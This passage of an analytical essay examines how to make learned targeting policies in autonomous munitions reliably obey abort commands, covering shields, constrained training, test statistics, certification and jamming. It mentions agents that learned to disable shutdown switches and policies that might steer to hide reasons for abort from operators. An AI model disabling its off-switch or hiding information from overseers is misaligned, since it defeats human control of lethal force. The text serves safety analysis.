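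The simplest shield for an abort removes the engage action as soon as the command flag switches to 1 and hands control to a break-off controller. That controller can be software with no learned parts. It turns the munition away, disarms the warhead and overrides the policy until the operator gives new authorisation.

This rule isn't enough by itself. If the policy has already put the munition into such a fast, steep dive that turning away would take 4 seconds, removing the engage action 3 seconds before impact doesn't help. The shield therefore also has to restrict the policy before any command arrives, by blocking actions that would take the munition out of the break-off set too early. With the invented delays, the full set of rules would be:

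| Situation | What the shield permits |
|---|---|
| No abort command, link working, more than 3 seconds to impact | Any action that keeps a 3-second break-off possible until 3 seconds before impact |
| No abort command, link working, 3 seconds or less to impact | Any action |
| Abort command received | Only the break-off controller, which disarms at once and turns away if it can |
| No message for 1 second | Only the break-off controller, if that is the chosen default |

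For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the shield can be a mask that gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero. For continuous steering, it can be a projection that replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both, as well as recovery policies, which learn to take over when the main policy is about to enter an unsafe state. A learned recovery policy would be a poor choice here because the guarantee would again depend on a neural network.

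A designer can also build the mask or projection into the policy as its last layer. The network then cannot output a forbidden action, and training takes the restriction into account. This offers the same guarantee as a separate shield, but engineers have to inspect the layer together with the network that contains it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned, which is an advantage over every method that relies on training. Even with a policy that always tried to engage, the weapon would break off as long as the flag, the break-off calculation and the controller all work.

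*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested masks in gridworlds, using shields calculated from a model of each world. In the first, an agent could slip into lava. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few violations, while an agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but fell in throughout training. In the second, the shield was calculated for the worst possible behaviour by an opponent and permitted no risk. The agent consistently avoided the opponent and quickly learned to reach its goal.

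### Objections to shields

The most common objection is that a shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many earlier shields assume full knowledge of the safety-relevant parts of the environment. If the model assumes the manoeuvre takes 3 seconds, but ice on a fin makes it take 3.4, the munition will fail to turn away from some attacks that the guarantee covers.

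*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that filters with hard guarantees often need heavy computation or extensive expert knowledge. Filters that learn from data need less of both, but some can't handle abrupt changes in the dynamics, and others have to interact with the environment before any filter protects them. An agent that learns its shield's model during operation also has to explore to improve that model, which conflicts with staying safe.

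These problems are serious for a robot in an unfamiliar house but less so for a munition's break-off manoeuvre, because the manufacturer designed the airframe and can measure how it turns. A margin covers some of the remaining error. If the shield allows 4 seconds for the manoeuvre instead of 3, the cut-off moves from 5 seconds to 6. The guarantee then covers fewer commands but is more likely to hold.

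Sensor errors cause similar trouble. At 100 mph, an error of 50 metres in the distance to the target shifts the estimated time to impact by about 1.1 seconds. These errors affect only the rules that apply before a command arrives. Once the flag is 1, the break-off controller doesn't need the distance, because it should always disarm and turn away immediately.

The policy can also come to depend on the shield. Because the shield blocks any attempt to engage after an abort command, the policy can make that attempt every time without consequence, and training does not correct it. The policy may also fly the munition as close to the edge of the break-off set as the shield permits, which leaves no margin if the model is slightly wrong. If the shield fails once in 10,000 abort commands and the policy always tries to engage, the munition disobeys one command in 10,000. If the policy by itself would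 disobey only 1 per cent of commands, that rate falls to one in a million, provided the two failures are independent. A broken receiver that hides the command from both the policy and the shield would make them fail together.

A shield can also encourage an agent to avoid receiving abort commands. In Hudson's experiment, most of the agents that could not refuse shutdown learned to disable the switch. The lost-link default covers the case where a munition hides behind a ridge to block the signal, but the munition could still choose an approach that keeps a nearby street out of the camera's view, so that the operator doesn't see a reason to abort.

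One reply is to train the policy without abort commands and add the shield afterwards, as Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions suggests. The policy would then have no reason to avoid commands, but it would have no experience of the shield's limits, so it might often choose routes that lose the link and end in an automatic break-off. It would also not have learned to obey commands, so it would provide no backup if the shield failed.

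### What constrained training can do inside a shield

Constrained training can reduce the policy's dependence on the shield. The designer can assign a cost of 1 whenever the policy proposes to continue an attack after an abort command and the shield has to intervene. The cost must depend on the proposed action, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic, the network that predicts future reward, on the action the system actually carried out.

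The budget now limits how often the shield steps in. A budget of 0.01 per abort command allows it to step in after one command in a hundred. If training oscillates or exceeds the budget, the shield steps in more often, but no extra strikes result. The budget can also be positive without permitting any disobedience in flight, so the Slater condition can hold and the convergence theorems for Lagrangian training become relevant again, at least for the simple policies they cover.

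An average limit is also useful for requirements that are hard to express as a list of forbidden actions. For example, no single steering command keeps the operator uninformed. A designer can use the costs suggested earlier, for losing the link or for diving before the camera has shown the target area for ten seconds, and add one for approaching so fast that the operator has little time before the cut-off. An average limit suits these costs better than it suits disobedience. If 5 per cent of dives show the street for only eight seconds, the operator has less time to judge the scene on those sorties, but the abort command still works.

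## Testing and certification: what would support a per-episode claim

Whether a munition relies on its training or on a shield, someone has to measure how often the finished weapon complies with abort commands. Testers can fly it, send abort commands and count the failures. These counts can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, so tests support the weaker kind of per-episode guarantee, in which each abort command works with at least a stated probability.

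### How many aborts a test needs

Let p be the probability that the weapon disobeys an abort command. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 0.001, the tester needs enough trials that a weapon with p = 0.001 would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

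That means 2,995 trials without a single failure.

| Claimed ceiling on disobedience | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One failure raises the third figure from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. A good weapon can also fail the test. If it fails to abort on only 1 command in 10,000, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, its true failure rate has to be about 1 in 58,000, so a manufacturer has to build a weapon that is far more reliable than it wants to claim.

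The formula assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Three thousand aborts over one test range at noon are closer to one trial repeated than to 3,000 independent trials. The mix of targets also matters. In the earlier example, where missile launchers account for 2 per cent of abort commands, a representative set of 2,995 trials contains about 60 launcher aborts. If all 60 succeed, the testers can conclude only that the munition disobeys fewer than about 5 per cent of launcher aborts. They also need a second set of sorties with no abort command, to detect a munition that breaks off every attack.

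### Ten disobeyed orders in ten thousand

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an armed force that sends 10,000 abort commands over a war should expect ten to be disobeyed, though the rate may sound small to the operator of one munition. If p is the probability that a command is disobeyed, the chance of at least one disobeyed command in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At this rate, that chance passes 50 per cent at 693 commands and reaches 99.995 per cent at 10,000.

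p has to be about one in a million for a 99 per cent chance of getting through all 10,000 without a disobeyed order. Demonstrating that p is this low takes the three million trials in the last row of the table.

The ten failures may also be clustered. Every munition of a type carries the same network, so if snow on the lens causes it not to respond to the abort command, all ten may occur on the same winter morning.

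### Butler and Finelli on ultra-high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), makes the classic argument against establishing very high software reliability by testing. It starts from the point that software does not wear out. A program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, and the only randomness is in which inputs arrive. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a particular stream of inputs.

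Their main case is a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Nobody is asking for a failure rate of one in a billion from an abort command, and Butler and Finelli's argument is much weaker at 1 in 1,000. They also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. An abort function comes closer to this than a flight controller does, because it usually receives at most one command per sortie. Testing a one-in-a-million claim in simulation is feasible, since three million simulated attacks of 60 seconds each would take 5.7 years on one computer running at normal speed, or about two days on a thousand. With real munitions, even the 2,995 flights needed for 1 in 1,000 would be a very large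 programme, and only real flights test the actual receiver, fins and fuze.

Engineers have models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly the rate of new bugs falls as testers find and fix them. In one experiment, removing a handful of bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that finding the last bug they needed to remove to reach their target would take 340,000 years. A neural network has no such trend to extend, because retraining it on a sortie that went wrong also changes its behaviour in sorties that went right. The count of successful trials therefore starts again from zero after each retraining.

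The usual shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of two moderately reliable components can greatly understate how often both fail together. An earlier example combined a shield that fails once in 10,000 commands with a policy that disobeys once in 100 to get a joint failure rate of one in a million. If the policy disobeys on every command that defeats the shield, the true rate is one in 10,000. At that rate, a test of 2,995 aborts would still show no joint failure about three times out of four, so passing it is poor evidence that the rates can be multiplied.

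Experimental evidence supports the worry. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, then ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify for software are "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), written at the British defence ministry's own laboratory, is more hopeful. It argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore worries that standards won't require a figure because some projects can't produce one, and that a project which only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk. An abort function looks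 like a good candidate for quantification, provided the claim stays near 1 in 1,000.

### Proving the part that can be proved

Formal verification proves that a system meets a requirement, instead of testing a sample of runs. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a robot's mission as a finite-state machine, a chart of goals joined by permitted transitions. A goal can end in success, in final failure, or because the robot recognises that it is about to break a constraint. Software can then check the whole chart to prove that no possible run breaks a constraint. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

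The proof assumes that the vehicle recognises a coming breach, which is nearly all of the difficulty for a constraint such as "do not endanger civilians". An abort command is much easier to handle, because the vehicle only has to read a flag. A break-off controller might have four modes, a command flag, a link timer with eleven values and a flag for fresh authorisation. A program can check all 176 combinations for a way back to the attack without new permission. It could not check every possible image from a small greyscale camera, because the number of possible images is about 740,000 digits long.

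Brutzman and colleagues doubt that reward-based learning can offer absolute guarantees, because the reward for a mission goal may outweigh the constraint. They credit other researchers with some progress on constraining Markov decision processes. Their own proof covers only the mission chart, so whether the fins move or the warhead disarms must still be tested.

A second component that is simple enough to be entirely free of faults also gets around part of the independence problem. Whether the shield contains a fault is settled before any command arrives, so it cannot depend on which command arrives. This gives

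P(both fail) ≤ P(policy disobeys) × P(shield contains a fault).

If a policy has been tested to 1 in 1,000 and engineers put the chance of any fault in the shield at 1 per cent, multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000. The 1 per cent is a judgement, and it has to cover the receiver and everything else the shield needs. The product also averages over two very different situations. There is a 99 per cent chance that the shield has no fault and the fleet never disobeys. There is a 1 per cent chance that the shield has a fault, in which case it may fail whenever the policy does, leaving the armed force with ten disobeyed orders in 10,000.

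### What rocket ranges require

Rockets have had an abort command for decades. A flight termination system, separate from the guidance system, ends the flight of a rocket that strays. The older US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

The rule let the operator calculate the figure from the system's parts, so nobody had to destroy 2,995 rockets to show it. The calculation had to use a statistically valid model that accounted for every subsystem and for the effects of storage, transport, handling and maintenance.

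In March 2026 the FAA (2026), the US aviation regulator, moved all launch licensing to a newer rule called Part 450. The rule has two grades of flight safety system, and the grade a rocket needs depends on how many casualties a failure would cause on average. A rocket needs the stricter grade above 0.01 casualties per failure. The lesser grade is enough between 0.001 and 0.01, and for this grade the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on how to comply, calls for a reliability of 0.900 at 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take only 29 successes with no failures, but the draft doesn't require them. It treats the figure as met if the operator follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. A munition diving on a street where someone has just appeared would be far above the 0.01 threshold for the stricter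 grade.

Three details of the FAA draft would transfer well to abort commands:

- Reliability includes not terminating a healthy flight, so a system that always aborts gets no credit.
- Component tests go beyond the worst conditions the operator expects in flight, by a set margin.
- If the termination system can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act, the operator must count its reliability as zero.

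The draft does not cover the software in the termination system. For the stricter grade, operators can take a standard from the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges, and adapt it to their own vehicle. SpARC, an industry committee on launch licensing, confirms that the FAA accepts this approach. Under eCFR's *Means of compliance*, the FAA must accept a method before an operator can apply with it.

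The older rules also set two separate requirements. Operators had to keep the overall risk to the public below a cap, and they had to fit a termination system that met its own standards. Ground Based Space Matters' *The FAA Requires both Positive Safety Controls and Risk Caps* (2017) warned operators that meeting the cap did not justify waiving a termination requirement. The cost budget in constrained training resembles the cap, so by the same logic, a munition whose average disobedience is within budget would still need a working abort device.

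### Rating software by what it could do

When nobody can measure a program's failure rate, safety standards usually regulate how engineers develop it. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, grades software by how severe the hazard is and how much control the software has over it, and a higher grade requires more rigorous design and testing. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) similarly ties the requirements for each item to how critical it is. A learned policy that could complete a strike unaided would belong near the top of either scale.

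SpARC complains that the FAA makes operators rate their software as though independent safeguards, including hardware watchdogs and the termination system itself, did not exist. Launch companies have an interest in less paperwork, but the complaint has some merit for a learned policy with a shield. Nobody knows how to produce the evidence the network would need if it were graded without the shield. If the grade counts the shield, the network can be mediocre at obeying abort commands, as long as the shield shares no receiver, power supply or sensor with it. The danger is that a designer claims credit for this separation and then saves weight by sharing the receiver.

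### Learned controllers in flight

Flight tests of learned controllers follow the same pattern. Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots in the cockpit ready to take over. The test team relied on these pilots and on limits around the network, so it did not have to certify the network before letting it fly.

This arrangement is called run-time assurance when the safeguard is automatic. For example, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It works the same way whether a person or software is flying.

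These flights provide little evidence about how often a learned controller misbehaves. Twenty flights without a takeover would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 14 per cent of flights need one, and that assumes nobody changed the software between flights. A munition also has no pilot aboard to take over, so its safeguard has to be a device.

A small device is much quicker to test. Suppose the abort function has four parts that must all work: a receiver, a flag, a break-off controller and a disarming mechanism. To keep the total failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the designer could allow each part a rate of 1 in 4,000. Keeping the overall confidence at 95 per cent then takes about 17,500 successful trials per part, or about a day on a test bench at five seconds per trial. Testing the parts separately misses faults in how they fit together, so some full flights are still necessary.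 The results remain valid when the developer retrains the targeting network, as long as the connection between the device and the network doesn't change. If the abort response is inside the network, every retraining requires another 2,995 flights.

### Jamming, deception and new missions

All of these figures assume that test conditions resemble conditions in use. But an enemy, unlike vibration on a rocket, changes in response to what engineers have tested for.

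A radio pattern that makes the munition miss its abort command might turn up by chance in only one trial in 100,000. A run of 2,995 trials would then have a 97 per cent chance of never including it. An enemy who found the pattern could transmit it during every attack, raising the disobedience rate from 1 in 100,000 to 100 per cent. Random trials estimate the weapon's average performance under ordinary conditions, so running more of them hardly helps to find the worst case, which is what the enemy is looking for. Testers would have to search for the worst case themselves, and even a long search that found nothing would not give a figure for p.

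A new mission can cause the same problem even when nobody intends it. Two thousand successful aborts over open sea are weak evidence that aborts will work over a city, where buildings block the link and operators send commands later. The FAA's rule on survival suggests a sensible default of treating the abort function's reliability as zero in any untested condition. Commanders would then know not to rely on it near civilians unless it had been tested in those conditions.

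Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that newer Pentagon test procedures call for electronic attack and adversarial inputs in trials of autonomous weapons. He adds that they don't yet explicitly require testers to record what the weapon was permitted to do at each moment.

### Withdraw at once, restore slowly

Oktenli is concerned about what happens after a weapon correctly loses permission to attack, for example because its link drops or its navigation becomes unreliable. If the software restores permission as soon as a single clean reading crosses the threshold, an enemy can switch the weapon between permitted and forbidden states by pulsing a jammer, which may be cheaper and harder to locate than one that runs continuously.

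Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Designers would state the conditions for each class of action in advance. Failure of any mandatory condition would withdraw permission at once, while recovery would require lasting evidence, independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination. The restored permission would be valid only for the evidence that justified it, so a change of target track or software version would cancel it. Testers would then try to make the recovery rule fail, plotting the weapon's permissions throughout. Oktenli cites a similar proposal in the Army's *Military Review*, that commanders withdraw a weapon's delegated authority when its reliability degrades.

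Suppose a jammed link looks clean by chance in one sample out of ten, and the weapon takes ten samples a second. If a single clean sample restores permission, the weapon regains it within a second about 65 per cent of the time. Requiring twenty clean samples in a row makes an accidental recovery practically impossible, but the enemy controls the jammer and can turn it off for two seconds. After an abort command, clean data therefore cannot replace new authorisation from the operator.

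Continuous jamming would still stop attacks, as it would under the lost-link default. Oktenli proposes that the weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might still navigate, track a target or return to a set area, and some targets might remain eligible if several onboard sensors agree. This approach offers little benefit for a small missile ten seconds from impact.

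### Compared with weapons that nobody can recall

This standard may seem odd, since armed forces have used missiles that no one can recall since the 1980s. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz says new autonomous weapons should be "as good as or better than existing weapon systems". Even a bad abort function looks good compared with a radar-guided missile that continues its attack even if the radar is on the roof of a school. If operators wanted to stop 10,000 attacks, the old missile would continue all 10,000, a munition that fails to abort one time in ten would continue 1,000, and one that fails 1 time in 1,000 would continue ten.

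This is a strong argument against keeping such a munition off the battlefield until someone proves it perfect. It weakens if commanders launch at more doubtful targets because they can abort. Suppose operators notice the problem and send the abort command in time in 80 per cent of bad attacks. With disobedience at 1 in 1,000, the munition still completes about 20 per cent of them, so the benefit disappears once commanders launch about five times as many bad attacks. Reducing disobedience to one in a million raises that break-even point only from 4.98 times to 5.00. Once disobedience is down to 1 in 1,000, giving the operator a better view and more time would do more good than reducing it further.

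Horowitz also argues that armed forces have every incentive to make their weapons reliable, because their own lives depend on them. This holds for a weapon that might explode in the launcher, but the incentive is weaker for abort compliance because a disobeyed abort mostly harms people near the target.

The comparison also depends on which existing weapon is the baseline. HAROP and Switchblade already have abort functions, which an ordinary program can carry out. A munition that relies on its trained policy to abort would be better than the radar-guided missile but could be worse than the munitions it would replace.
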